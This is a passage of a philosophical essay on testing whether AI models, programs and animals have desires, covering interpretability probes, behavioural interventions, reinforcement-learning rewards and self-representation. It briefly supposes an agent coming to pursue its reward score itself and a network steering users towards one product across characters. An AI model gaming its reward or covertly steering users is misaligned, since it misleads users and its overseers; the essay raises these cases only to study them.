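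Interventions had mixed results. The researchers took pairs of 7 by 7 grids that called for different moves and copied the model's activations on one grid into its run on the other. In 456 attempts, copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move. Copying them at every layer always changed it, if this was done at the symbols of the grid or just before the model's answer. However, replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's symbols is nearly the same as showing it the other grid. The Othello and maze experiments were more informative, because a much narrower change had a predictable effect. In GPT-OSS-20B the information seems to be spread across layers, and nobody has yet shown that the model uses the particular patterns the probes found.

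### The instructions supplied the goal

If later experiments do show this, the model would have an internal state that represents the position of the G and guides its moves. It would still be unclear whether the model wants to reach the G. The researchers told it to go from A to G in as few steps as possible, and the G was in the text it was given. A model told to avoid the G, or to count the walls around it, would presumably also need to keep track of where it is.

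The probes also decoded a fact about the current grid, like the rat's information about where the dish is. No probe looked for a representation of the outcome in question, which was for the model's marker to be on the G. The decoded moves come closer, since they were still in the future, but a system can represent a route to a place without representing arrival there as the goal. Testing whether the goal itself drives the system's behavior requires changing what is at stake for the system, not just decoding its representation of the grid more accurately.

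### Information the system does not use

The grid study's probes at least had to recover something the model needed for its task. In other cases, the information may be in the activations only because it is in the text. Garg re-examined a study in which probes on the chatbot Llama-2-Chat identified a user's age, gender, education and social class from a conversation, with accuracies of 94 to 98%. A classifier given only words and word fragments from the same conversations, without a language model, scored 92 to 98%. Another AI model had written most of the conversations to suit each type of user, so the wording contained the clues. Garg concludes that the accuracies don't show whether the chatbot represents its users.

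The same could easily happen with goals. If someone types "I want water" and a probe on a language model then outputs "water" as the goal, the probe may be detecting only the words in the sentence. Comparing it with a classifier given only the text would reveal this. An intervention could then show whether the model uses the information.

### The observer's concept and the system's own

A probe can only detect the categories its designer chose. Black and white were natural categories for people who play Othello, and the probes that used them gave a true but awkward description of what the network was doing. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that the network had no representation of the board. Failing to find a goal with one set of categories is likewise weak evidence that the system has none.

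Researchers can easily mistake a representation they have labelled "goal" for a representation of a goal. In the grid study, the square labelled "goal" always contained the letter G, so the probe would have done equally well whether the model represented that square as the place to reach or just as the place with a G. The maze network is similarly ambiguous. Its training never separated the cheese from the top right corner, so an observer who had watched only the training mazes could have called either one its goal. In new mazes, the mouse pursued both.

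Some newer methods depend less on the observer's choice of categories. Goldstein and Levinstein mention sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many separate features without anyone specifying in advance what to look for, so the features are more likely to be ones the network relies on. Someone still has to examine what activates each feature and name it, and a feature that is active whenever a model is working towards something could be named "goal", "task" or "instruction" on much the same evidence.

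## Checking that the goal is wanted and not merely represented

A probe that finds a representation of an outcome doesn't show whether the system wants that outcome, fears it or merely predicts it. To tell these attitudes apart, an observer has to find out what the representation does.

A system can also represent a goal without pursuing it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested six language models on messages whose senders wanted something they had not stated. Probes showed that all six models internally represented what the sender was trying to achieve, but three of them answered only the literal message. Anyone with only the probe results would have expected all six to be equally helpful.

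### The belief box and the desire box

Jerry Fodor pictured belief and desire as boxes that contain inner sentences. On this view, wanting a drink is having an inner sentence that means "I drink" in the desire box, and believing that one is drinking is having the same sentence in the belief box. Pautz explains in *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire* that a sentence is in a box if it has a certain functional relation to the rest of the system, wherever it is stored.

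The coordinates stored in the grid program work as a target if the routine that chooses moves searches for the shortest route to them, and as a hazard if it keeps the marker at least two squares away. This is true whatever name the programmer gave them.

Fodor said little about what puts a sentence in the belief box or the desire box. Pautz builds on a tentative suggestion by Fodor and Ernest Lepore that beliefs and desires together cause actions that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. For example, Charlie, a chimpanzee, pokes a stick into a hole in a tree because he wants termites and believes the stick will get them out. This suggestion defines the two boxes together, so an observer can't test for a desire without assuming something about what the system believes.

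*A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire* (Pearce, 2016) shows that a representation's effect on action depends on whether it is held as a desire or a belief. If you want a job and believe that bribing the recruiter would get it for you, you will tend to offer a bribe. If you merely believe that you will get the job, and have the same belief about the bribe, nothing follows about what you will do.

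Pearce nevertheless thinks that roles are the wrong way to define desire. A character in a Molière play says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it puts people to sleep. Pearce argues that if a desire is by definition a state that makes people act in certain ways, mentioning it similarly fails to explain why they act in those ways. Pearce proposes instead that desires differ from beliefs in content, because they represent things as rewarding. This may be a better account of what a desire is, but an observer would still have to study roles. To find out whether a state represents water as rewarding, and not just as wet or nearby, the observer would have to see how the state affects what the rat does.

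### Fodor's three conditions

Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote the conditions that Fodor set for states to count as beliefs and desires. Applied to a desire, they are:

1. It has a content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy.
2. It has causal effects.
3. The generalisations that people implicitly rely on when they explain behaviour by desires are largely true of it.

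Fodor stipulated these conditions and declined to defend them, remarking that "squabbling about intuitions strikes me as vulgar". The first two are easy to meet. Even a slip of paper with "I want water" on it has content, at least for people who can read it, and it might cause someone to fetch a glass. Whether something has a desire therefore depends mostly on the third condition.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some programs built around language models meet all three. In a simulated town called Smallville, each character has a text file that records its goals and memories, and a language model uses the file to plan the character's day. One character's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited all the residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. The sentence in the file clearly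 guided what the character did. However, this doesn't show what the character would have done if the party had become pointless or someone else had already organised it.

### Five interventions

An observer can test the usual generalisations about desire by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a thirsty rat always runs down the left arm of a maze to a dish of water.

1. Change a belief about the means. If the rat sees someone move the water to the right arm, it should turn right.
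2. Block the usual route. If there is a barrier across the left arm and a longer way round, the rat should look for the longer way.
3. Bring the outcome about. The observer gives the rat plenty of water before it sets off. It should then stop running for water, at least for a while.
4. Make the outcome worthless. The observer makes the water taste foul and lets the rat try it in another cage. Back in the maze, the rat should be less keen to run to the dish, even though running there has never led to a bad experience. Animal researchers use this method to separate goals from habits.
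5. Add a competing goal. The observer puts food in the right arm. The rat should sometimes give up the water for the food, depending on how thirsty and how hungry it is.

The table compares what should happen if the state that represents drinking is a desire with what should happen in three other cases. A prediction represents the outcome as likely, such as the rat's expectation that a keeper will bring water at noon. A mere description represents the outcome but does not influence what the system does.

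| Intervention | Desire | Habit | Prediction | Mere description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a belief about the means | The system switches to the new means | It repeats the old movement | It expects the outcome more or less strongly, but does nothing about it | No change in behaviour |
| Block the usual route | It looks for another route | It stops, or keeps trying the same movement | It stops expecting the outcome | No change in behaviour |
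| Bring the outcome about | It stops pursuing the outcome | It makes the movement whenever the usual cue appears | The prediction comes true | No change in behaviour |
| Make the outcome worthless | It loses interest as soon as it learns this | It carries on until it slowly unlearns the movement | It still expects the outcome | No change in behaviour |
| Add a competing goal | It weighs one outcome against the other | The stronger cue wins, whatever the outcomes are worth | It changes its expectation only if the outcome is now less likely | No change in behaviour |

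Blocking the route to an outcome is the best way to distinguish a desire for it from a prediction of it, because a prediction can also cause the outcome. Stampe's tennis player serves a double fault because he expects to, but if someone else took over the serving, he wouldn't look for another way to lose the point.

The best test for a habit is to make the outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour continues. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model often picked up a key when there was no door to open. That looks more like a habit than a desire to use the key, though a system that wanted keys for their own sake would do the same.

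Bringing the outcome about is a useful test only if the system notices that it has happened. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes a formal account by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, on which an agent keeps a goal it intends to achieve until it believes that the goal is achieved, unachievable or no longer relevant. A rat that doesn't know there is water in its cage may therefore go on searching. Even a very thirsty rat may give up if it finds every route to the water blocked, so an observer who blocks too many routes could mistake a desire for a habit.

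### The thermostat and the grid program

The thermostat passes only one of the five tests. If a fire warms the room to 20 degrees, it switches off the heating. But it has no beliefs about how to heat the room that an observer could change. If the boiler breaks, the circuit stays closed and nothing else happens, however many electric heaters there are in the room. The thermostat goes on heating the house after everyone has moved out. It has nowhere to store a second goal, such as saving fuel, to weigh against the first.

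The grid program does better. If a programmer edits its map to show a gap in a wall, the program heads for the gap. If it then runs into the wall, it finds another way, provided it can update the map. If the programmer moves the marker to the target square, the program stops.

It is less clear how to make reaching the square worthless. Water is worth something to a rat because of its taste and its effect on thirst, and an experimenter can change either. The program has only the square's coordinates. If the programmer wanted the marker to reach the square in order to win a game, and the game is now over, the program still carries on, as a habit would. But a person who wanted to stand on a mountain for its own sake might also keep climbing after learning that the top has no view. The test works only if the system wants the outcome for some further reason, or if something in the system determines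 how much the outcome is worth to it.

The program also fails the competition test if it can store only one target. A programmer could let it store several, give each a score and subtract a penalty for every step. With a penalty of 1 per step, it would choose a square worth 6 points two steps away over one worth 10 points eight steps away, since 6 − 2 is more than 10 − 8. This is a simple version of what the rat does with food and water. The improved program seems to have something like a desire in Fodor's sense, though it's unclear from "largely true" how many of the usual generalisations must hold.

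### Where a trained agent's desire might be

Now suppose that the programmer trains the grid program by reinforcement learning instead of writing its rules by hand. The training software gives it a reward of 1 when the marker reaches the target square and 0 for every other move. The agent keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward will follow if it makes move $a$ from square $s$. After each move, the learning rule corrects the estimate:

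$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the move, $s'$ is the new square, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first time the agent reaches the target, its estimate for the last move rises to 0.5. If it takes the same route again, its estimate for the second-to-last move rises to 0.225. With enough practice, the estimates for the last three moves settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the agent reaches the target by always choosing the move with the highest estimate.

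The reward function, the rule that gives 1 for the target and 0 for everything else, is part of the training software, though people often describe it as what the agent wants. The programmer can delete it after training, and the agent will still go to the target. The reward signal was only a number for correcting the estimates, and a system can learn from such a number without representing it as something to pursue.

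The same rewards can produce different goals. For example, the mouse studied by Mini and colleagues sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. Rewards during training are therefore evidence of what an agent will pursue, but not proof. An agent could also come to want reward itself, for example if its score was always visible on the screen. An observer could test for this by making the score go up when the agent does something other than reach the target, and seeing whether it pursues the score or the target.

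The value estimates are inside the agent and affect its choices, so they are a better candidate. They resemble what Spurrett calls preferences. But an estimate of 0.9 for moving right doesn't specify what makes moving right worthwhile. The estimates also change slowly when the outcome becomes worthless. If the programmer sets the reward for the target to 0 and leaves the learning rule on, the first unrewarded trip lowers the estimate for the last move from 1 to 0.5. The estimates for earlier moves stay the same, so the agent sets off for the target again, as if from habit.

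Some agents have no value estimates, only a policy, which is a rule for choosing a move in each situation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that even simple agents of this kind might have desires on theories like Stalnaker's, which define belief and desire by dispositions to act. A representationalist would look for a separate representation of the goal, such as the activations Mini and colleagues changed to redirect the mouse, and then use the five interventions to check its role.

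Schroeder's reward-based theory requires a creature's own representation of the outcome to drive its learning, so it doesn't identify desire with the reward signal either. In the grid example, the training software checks where the marker is, so no representation in the agent drives the learning. On this theory, an agent would be more likely to have a desire if it worked out for itself whether it had reached the target and then learned from the result.

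### Williams's test for intentions

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has checked two kinds of internal state in language models against what philosophers say about intentions. Williams explains in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* that an intention typically directs action instead of describing the world, can concern the distant future, can be abstract, involves commitment, and plays a part in planning.

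One candidate is the function vector. A language model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will probably continue with "down". Researchers found the parts of the network that contributed most to correct answers like this, averaged their outputs over many examples, and added the averages into a single list of numbers, the function vector. When they inserted it while a model was processing the word "common", with no examples to copy, the model produced "rare".

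The other candidate comes from the rhyming experiment mentioned earlier. Anthropic's model Claude read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for other possible endings, such as "habit", became active before Claude wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" feature affected the words leading up to the ending, and suppressing it made Claude unlikely to end the line with "rabbit".

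Both candidates help to cause the output they represent, and in that sense they direct what the model does. Williams adds two qualifications. While a model is still reading its prompt, the same states may only describe the text. And if the model was rewarded only for predicting text that people had written, training may not have selected these states for their effect on the model's own writing.

The evidence for abstraction is better, since the function vector represents finding opposites in general rather than any particular word. The candidates can also concern words at least ten places ahead, though a plan to retire looks much further ahead than that. Williams thinks the evidence for planning is fairly strong in the rhyming case, where the need for a rhyme activates suitable words and the chosen word then shapes the rest of the line.

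The candidates do worst on commitment. Someone may want both to eat chocolate cake and to lose weight, but forming an intention settles which one to pursue. In Claude, "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and both influenced the line. The model then picks each word partly at random, according to its calculated probabilities. In Williams's illustration, it might end the line with "rabbit" seven times out of ten. Williams concludes that these states bias what the model does without committing it to one outcome.

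In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) reply that people keep fallback plans too. Someone who intends to do one thing may choose a way of doing it that leaves a good alternative open, so the alternative affects how they carry out their plan. If so, the influence of "habit" on a line that ends in "rabbit" doesn't show a lack of commitment.

This is a good reply to the argument from shared influence, but not to the one from chance. People normally turn to a fallback when something goes wrong with their first plan, whereas Claude might end the line with "habit" when nothing has gone wrong. An observer could compare how often the model changes its ending when "rabbit" still fits and when the user has ruled that word out. Friedman and Duede would welcome this experiment, since their main complaint is that researchers examine internal states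 without varying the situation enough. They recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the state being tested for.

Williams's result counts less against desires than against intentions, because desires often conflict and several can influence an action at once, as "rabbit" and "habit" do. To treat the "rabbit" feature as a desire, an observer would still need to know, for example, whether it fades when the user says the poem no longer has to rhyme.

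### Desires that the interventions miss

All five interventions depend on a change in what the system does, so they miss desires that no action could fulfil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire that pi be a rational number. Defenders of action-based theories can call this a wish and not a desire, or say that the person has a disposition to act, but one that no sensible person would follow.

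Other desires could lead to action, but something masks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite who believed in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong and was careful not to show it. Such a person could also have wanted the purges to end and done nothing about it. An observer could remove whatever is masking the desire and see what the person does, but would first have to know what to remove. It may be true that the person would act if it were safe, if they had the energy and if they didn't want something else more, but with enough such conditions an observer could attribute almost any desire to anyone.

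Two inner errors could also cancel each other out. Pautz imagines a prehuman ancestor without language who gets cheese for pressing a button when two chips differ in colour and an electric shock for pressing it when they match. One day the chips are red and green, but a malfunction puts the inner sentence "the colours are the same" into the belief box. By coincidence, another faulty sentence there now means "if I press when they are the same, I get cheese". The ancestor still presses the button, and their experiences and what they would do in any situation are also unchanged.

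On a simple version of Fodor's theory, the ancestor now has false beliefs about the colours. Pautz finds this incredible and concludes that we should understand beliefs and desires in terms of experience and behaviour, not inner sentences. A representationalist could accept the strange result, or say that the faulty sentences don't belong in the belief box. No intervention on the ancestor's situation could settle the matter, because Pautz has stipulated that every intervention would have the same outcome.

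### Systems that pass too easily

The interventions can also detect wants where we might hesitate to see any. An addict may look for a new supplier when the old one disappears and pay a high price for the drug, yet find nothing appealing in it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Chris Heathwood's distinction between wanting something in this behavioural sense and being genuinely attracted to it. The five interventions mostly test for the behavioural sense. To test for attraction, an observer could ask how the disposition arose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the suggestion that a system is genuinely attracted to an action only if it chose the action by reasoning from its basic goals, which would exclude addiction and routine habits.

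Engineers can also build devices that pass individual tests. A heating controller with a backup heater passes the blocking test, and one that balances warmth against the price of fuel passes the competition test. A car's satnav passes most of the tests. It changes its directions when it receives a report of a closed road, finds a new route if the driver misses a turning, stops giving directions at the destination, and can balance a shorter journey against the cost of tolls. But if the driver no longer needs to get there, the satnav will keep giving directions until the driver cancels them, because only the driver had a reason for the journey.

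## Checking whose desire it is: the link between goal, want and self

A satnav passes most of the tests for wanting to reach a destination, although only the driver wants to get there. An observer who finds a goal in a system still has to find out whose goal it is. One idea is to look inside the system for three representations: one of a goal, such as water, one of wanting, and one of the system itself. If all three were active and linked, the system would apparently be representing itself as wanting water, but people can represent themselves that way without wanting any.

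### Representing oneself as wanting water

Suppose Ana, a nurse, walks past a jug of water on her ward. What she does depends on what else is going on in her mind.

| Ana's state of mind | What she represents | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| She expects that a doctor will make her drink a litre of water before a scan | Water and herself | Walks past |
| She knows that a patient wants water | Water, wanting and the patient | Pours him a glass, if she wants to help him |
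| She is rehearsing a play and thinks of her line, "I want water" | Water, wanting and an "I" who is the character | Walks past |
| She has read that everyone wants to drink more water, and sincerely believes that she does too, but she never feels like it | Water, wanting and herself | Walks past |
| She is thirsty | Water, and perhaps herself | Pours herself a glass |

The sincere but mistaken belief is the most instructive case, because Ana has linked all three representations and the "I" does refer to her. In Fodor's terms, she has "I want water" in her belief box. A thirsty person has "I drink water" in the desire box, and that sentence doesn't mention wanting. Someone can want water without representing wanting, because the representation of drinking is a want in virtue of its effect on everything else.

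When Ana is thirsty, those effects occur in her own body. The process usually starts when her body lacks water. Her representation of drinking then combines with her information about where the water is to move her arms and legs. The representation fades after she drinks, but not after the patient drinks.

An observer can test for these connections by changing who gets the outcome. For example, they could give water to only one of two thirsty rats in neighbouring cages. If the rat without water has a state that represents drinking, and that state is its own thirst, the rat should keep looking for water. If the state only tracks what its neighbour wants, the state should change when the neighbour drinks.

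A desire can belong to one individual and concern another. If Ana pours water for a patient because she wants him to be comfortable, his drinking it satisfies the desire, but the desire is hers because it moves her to act.

### The shopper with the torn sack

An observer can't tell whether a system represents itself just by finding an internal state that stands for an individual and checking whether that individual is the system. A well-known example from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) shows why. Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every circuit of the counter. Eventually Perry realised that the sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

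The messy shopper Perry had been thinking about all along was Perry himself, but his behaviour changed only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The explanation fails if his name replaces "I". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have made him check his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had believed that he was Charles de Gaulle, he would have needed to hear that de Gaulle was making a mess.

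A more detailed description doesn't help either. Perry might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would still have had to believe that he was that philosopher. If he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket, the description would have been false, but he would still have been right that he was making a mess.

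The same thing happens with times. A professor who wants to be punctual knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only on realising that it starts now. Perry calls words like "I" and "now" essential indexicals because we can't explain the action without them. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry, 2022), he maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he originally meant.

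A perfect brain scan could therefore have misled an observer in the supermarket. It would have shown a representation of the messy shopper linked to a desire to make him stop. The man being scanned was the messy shopper, but the representation led him to look for somebody else.

### Wanting to be the cat on the roof

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, proposes more generally that what we believe or want is always a property we take ourselves to have, or want to have, rather than simply a way for the world to be. Examples of such properties are being healthy and living in a world where it has stopped raining.

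His main argument concerns two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of them he is. Suppose both want the world to stay exactly as it is. One of them could also want to be the god on the tallest mountain. He would then have an additional desire, but not one about how the world should be.

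Lewis finds nearly the same idea in W. V. Quine's example of a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. There may be a possible world with two very similar cats, one safe on a roof and one in a dog's jaws, and it makes no sense to ask whether our cat wants that world or fears it. The answer is to pair each world $w$ with an individual $x$ who lives in it. What the cat wants, $W$, and what it fears, $F$, are then sets of pairs:

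$$W=\{(w,x): x\text{ is safe on a roof in }w\}\qquad F=\{(w,x): x\text{ is in a dog's jaws in }w\}$$

The world with two cats contributes one pair to each set, and no pair belongs to both.

Decision theory works much as before with these pairs. Rudolf Lingens, a character Lewis borrows from Perry, is an amnesiac lost in a library. He knows he is one of two such men. One is at Stanford and has to go downstairs to get out, while the other is at Harvard and has to go up. If both go down, only one escapes, so Lingens can't tell whether he wants that until he knows which man he is. Suppose getting out has a utility of 1 for him, staying lost has a utility of 0, and he thinks there is a 60% chance that he is the man at Stanford. Going down then has an expected utility of 0.6 and going up has one of 0.4, whatever the other man does.

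On this account, two thirsty rats with identical brain states both want to drink, and each rat's desire is satisfied only if that rat drinks. Lewis makes a similar point about belief using Heimson, a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head could match Hume's in every way that affects what he believes, and still only Hume would be right. So an observer need not find anything in a rat's brain that identifies that particular rat.

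But Lewis doesn't explain what makes a physical state a case of taking oneself to have a property. *Primitive Self-Ascription* points out that he treats this relation as basic, rather than as ascribing a property to a self the way one might ascribe it to another person. The paper argues that treating it as basic requires "an almost Cartesian starting point". An observer who can examine only behaviour and physical parts needs something more definite.

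### A robot that leaks oil

Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, ask what a robot would need in order to take itself to the repair shop. Their robot, JP-B4, is leaking oil. Its program includes a rule that any leaking robot needs repair, and a routine for finding such a robot, grabbing it and towing it to the shop. If "I am leaking oil" is among its stored beliefs, JP-B4 looks for something called "I" and probably reports that it can't find it.

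The engineers could add a special case to the routine that sends the robot to the shop if the one in need of repair is named "JP-B4". They could also install language software that replaces "JP-B4" with "I" in everything the robot says. It would then say "I am leaking oil", using the word as well as anyone, but it would go to the shop because of the name "JP-B4". Anderson and Perlis conclude that the word "I" is neither necessary nor sufficient. They follow Ruth Millikan, who argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that the kind of relation an indexical has to its referent is not, in general, what lets someone act on the world. Perry can agree with much of this, since they quote his later explanation that indexicals seemed essential for expressing certain thoughts, not for having them.

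They propose that a token, meaning an internal symbol, is a self-representation for JP-B4 if it meets three conditions:

1. JP-B4 uses the token to represent something.
2. The token represents JP-B4.
3. Whenever JP-B4 acts on something under a description that has the token as its object, it is in fact acting on JP-B4.

Perry's "only bearded philosopher in the market" meets conditions 1 and 2 but fails condition 3, because intending to stop that philosopher would not have made Perry stop. Staff at a rehabilitation centre told Anderson and Perlis about brain-damaged patients with a similar problem. When someone asked the patients to put cream on their faces, they went to the bathroom and put it on the mirror.

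The robot also has to store information about itself under the right token. It can do this with sensors that can only measure its own body. A sensor in its elbow joint always measures that elbow, so the robot can store the readings under "JP-B4" without judging whose elbow it is. Recognising itself wouldn't be enough, because it would first have to know which of the robots it sees is JP-B4. If JP-B4 then sees oil where its joint sensors locate its elbow, it can conclude that JP-B4 is leaking.

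How much the robot knows about itself makes no difference. JP-B4 might have more detailed information about another robot, KQ-C5, than about itself. In one example, a team of rescue robots share all their perceptions and beliefs. JP-B4 believes a train is coming and it must run, while KQ-C5 believes it must keep still because of a tiger. Unless each robot keeps track of whose belief is whose, the train may crush JP-B4 while it stands still to avoid a tiger that is somewhere else.

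An observer can test this proposal by writing "is leaking oil" under one token after another and seeing which robot ends up in the repair shop. If JP-B4 tows KQ-C5 there, the token stands for another robot. If JP-B4 goes there itself, the token is a good candidate for a self-representation.

Condition 3 is less helpful with thirst. It covers actions that an agent performs on itself, such as washing its own face, but when a rat goes to a dish, the object of the action is the water. The rat is only the one acting, and nerve signals from its brain move only its own legs, so it might be able to want water without any token for itself.

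### Metzinger's model of volition

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gives self-representation a larger role, at least in conscious willing. In *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, Metzinger (2004) starts from what he calls a self-model, the brain's representation of the organism as a whole. The body is the only thing in our picture of the world that constantly supplies the brain with input from inside, and this keeps the self-model at the centre of that picture. Metzinger denies that there is a self in addition to the organism and its model.

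When someone decides to get up and fetch some juice, the brain simulates the action and briefly adds a representation of the goal to the simulation. According to Metzinger, it also represents the relation between the self-model and the goal, like an arrow pointing from one to the other, which is why the person experiences the decision as their own. Unlike Ana's mistaken belief, this model is part of the process that controls the action.

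Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, uses experiments on monkeys to support the connection with control. Researchers recorded the monkeys' brain signals and used them to drive a robot arm. The monkeys eventually stopped moving their own arms and operated the robot arm with brain activity alone. The researchers took this to mean that the brain had gradually absorbed the device into its maps of the body. Metzinger thinks the monkeys built the robot arm into their conscious self-model. However, when discussing other monkeys that had learned to pull in food with a rake, he admits that nobody knows whether they consciously felt that the tool was part of them.

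The model explains the experience of willing something better than it explains ownership. Metzinger notes that some people with mania are convinced that their own will causes everything that happens around them. Their brains represent them as the source of events they did not cause. If a brain can be wrong in this way, an observer cannot tell whose desire it is just by finding which individual the brain represents as having it.

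### Does a desire need a self-representation?

Infants and simple animals are the main reason to think that having a desire does not require an idea of oneself. A hungry newborn turns towards the breast and cries when someone takes it away, though few people would say that the newborn has any idea of itself. Adults can also lose most of what they know about themselves and still have desires. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, adapts Hector-Neri Castañeda's example of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory through an injury. The soldier no longer knows who he is, but he would presumably still reach for a glass of water.

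Anderson and Perlis's example of the robot JP-B4 suggests that a system needs a token for itself if it has to respond to the same information differently depending on whom it concerns. JP-B4 can see oil leaking from other robots as well as from itself, so it needs a token to mark which leak is its own. A rat feels dryness only in its own mouth, so it doesn't need to make that distinction. For a desire to be the rat's own, it might then only need to steer the rat's body.

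If steering a system is enough for ownership, even a thermostat qualifies, because its dial steers its own heating system and no one else's. If a want needs no representation of an owner, it is hard to say how a rat's thirst differs from a control loop that keeps the body's water at a certain level. If the rat represented itself, there would be something in the system for whom the water was wanted. Some desires plainly need a self-representation, since nobody could want to be famous, or to be the first to reach the water, without some way of distinguishing themselves from others.

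Adding a self-representation to a thermostat would not make it a better candidate for having desires. An engineer could give it a token that stood for the thermostat and met all three of Anderson and Perlis's conditions, perhaps so that it could switch itself off when it overheated. The thermostat would still respond to a cold room only by closing the circuit. The five interventions distinguish the rat from the thermostat much better, because the rat changes its route, loses interest in foul water and weighs drinking against eating.

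Passing those tests may already involve a very simple self-representation. To find a new route to the water, a rat has to keep track of where the dish is relative to itself, and JP-B4 cannot get to the repair shop without knowing its own position. Even the grid program stores the position of its marker and updates it after every move. If that counts, nearly every system that flexibly pursues a goal represents itself, but far fewer do if a self-representation has to be something like Metzinger's arrow. He speculates that the ability to consciously represent oneself as directed at a goal set humans apart from chimpanzees. If he is right, Fodor and Lepore's chimpanzee wants termites without being able to represent himself in that way.

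The best reason to require more of a desire's owner than a body comes from anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand does apparently purposeful things that the patient disowns. Bayne uses the syndrome to cast doubt on unconscious volition, and argues that volition is essentially conscious. Desire need not be conscious even if volition is, since desire can last through sleep. Suppose the hand takes someone else's glass while the patient protests. Whatever drives the hand is steering the patient's body, yet most of us would hesitate to say that the patient wants the glass. One explanation is that whatever drives the hand does not compete with the patient's desires in the usual way. Ana's wish to finish her round can override her thirst, but the patient's wish to leave the glass alone seems to have no control over the hand.

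### Having a desire, knowing it and saying so

Having a desire, believing that one has it and saying that one has it are different things with different causes, and an observer can check each separately. Quine's cat wants to be on the roof but probably has no beliefs about its wants. Ana believed she wanted more water when she did not, and in the play she says she wants water without believing that she does.

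People are sometimes wrong about themselves in basic ways. Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind and deny it, and Metzinger takes such cases to show that we can misrepresent ourselves without being able to notice. A sincere denial therefore does not prove that a desire is absent.

JP-B4's report "I am leaking oil" can be accurate because it expresses the belief that sends JP-B4 to the shop, even though that belief doesn't contain the word "I". If a robot says "I want oil", an observer should likewise find out which internal state produced the sentence, and whether that state also makes the robot look for oil. If it does, filling the tank should stop the robot both from looking for oil and from saying it wants some. If the robot goes on looking for oil after someone disconnects its speaker, the desire does not depend on the report.

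### Who wants water when a character asks for it

Someone who writes a novel about a thirsty sailor doesn't want water, and the sailor wants it only in the story. If a chatbot plays the sailor and says "I want water", the desire could have at least three owners: the character, the conversation, or the underlying network, which may be taking part in thousands of other conversations at the same time.

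The character is the weakest candidate for having the desire in this case. An internal state may well represent the sailor as thirsty and make the chatbot ask for water, but the requests stop if the user types that the sailor finds a barrel and drinks, even though nobody has drunk anything. The state keeps the story consistent, as the novelist's notes would. A character is a stronger candidate when its goals govern what it does in some environment. The Smallville character whose goal was to plan a party had its own file and its own place in the simulated town, and that goal made it invite the guests.

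Suppose that one network plays chess against itself, as White in one conversation and Black in another. If we attributed both goals to the network, it would want each side to beat the other. People have conflicting desires too, but Ana's thirst and her wish to finish her round compete to determine what she does next. The goals of White and Black never compete over a move, because each conversation produces only one side's moves. If a desire belongs to the thing whose actions it guides, these desires belong to the conversations. An interpretationist can accept this without assuming that anything with desires remains after a conversation ends.

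Another reason for not choosing the network comes from *Inferences are just folk psychology* (Metzinger, 2004), which argues that only whole persons can be directed at a goal, and that it is a mistake to say this of brains or their parts. On that view, thirst belongs to the rat and not to the cells that represent water, and a network's stored connections might be only a part of whatever has the desire. The comparison is hard to apply, though, because a chatbot lacks the obvious boundary that a rat has. The whole could be the network together with one conversation, or it could also include the tools and files that the conversation controls.

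The evidence that the network has a desire of its own would be stronger if the same goal appeared whichever character it was voicing, for example if the sailor, a doctor and a chess player all steered users towards the same product. A goal that came and went with the prompt would be evidence against this. People with dissociative identity disorder, who on Metzinger's account switch between several self-models, have one body that needs water whichever self-model is active. A network has no body to link the wants of its different characters, so any desires of its own would have to come from the connection weights set by training.

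## Applying the tests to brains

Nearly everyone agrees that people have desires, and most would say that a thirsty rat does too. Brains are therefore a good check on the tests, because a test that cannot detect a desire in a rat is unlikely to be much use elsewhere. Neuroscientists can also intervene in a brain directly, for example by passing a current through a patch of cortex, instead of only watching behaviour.

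### Brain writing

Suppose a neuroscientist finds a pattern of activity in a rat's brain and wonders whether it is the desire to drink. If brains contained something like written sentences, the neuroscientist could learn the language and read the desire in the brain. Dennett examined this idea in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975) and later summarized his doubts about it for Big Think.

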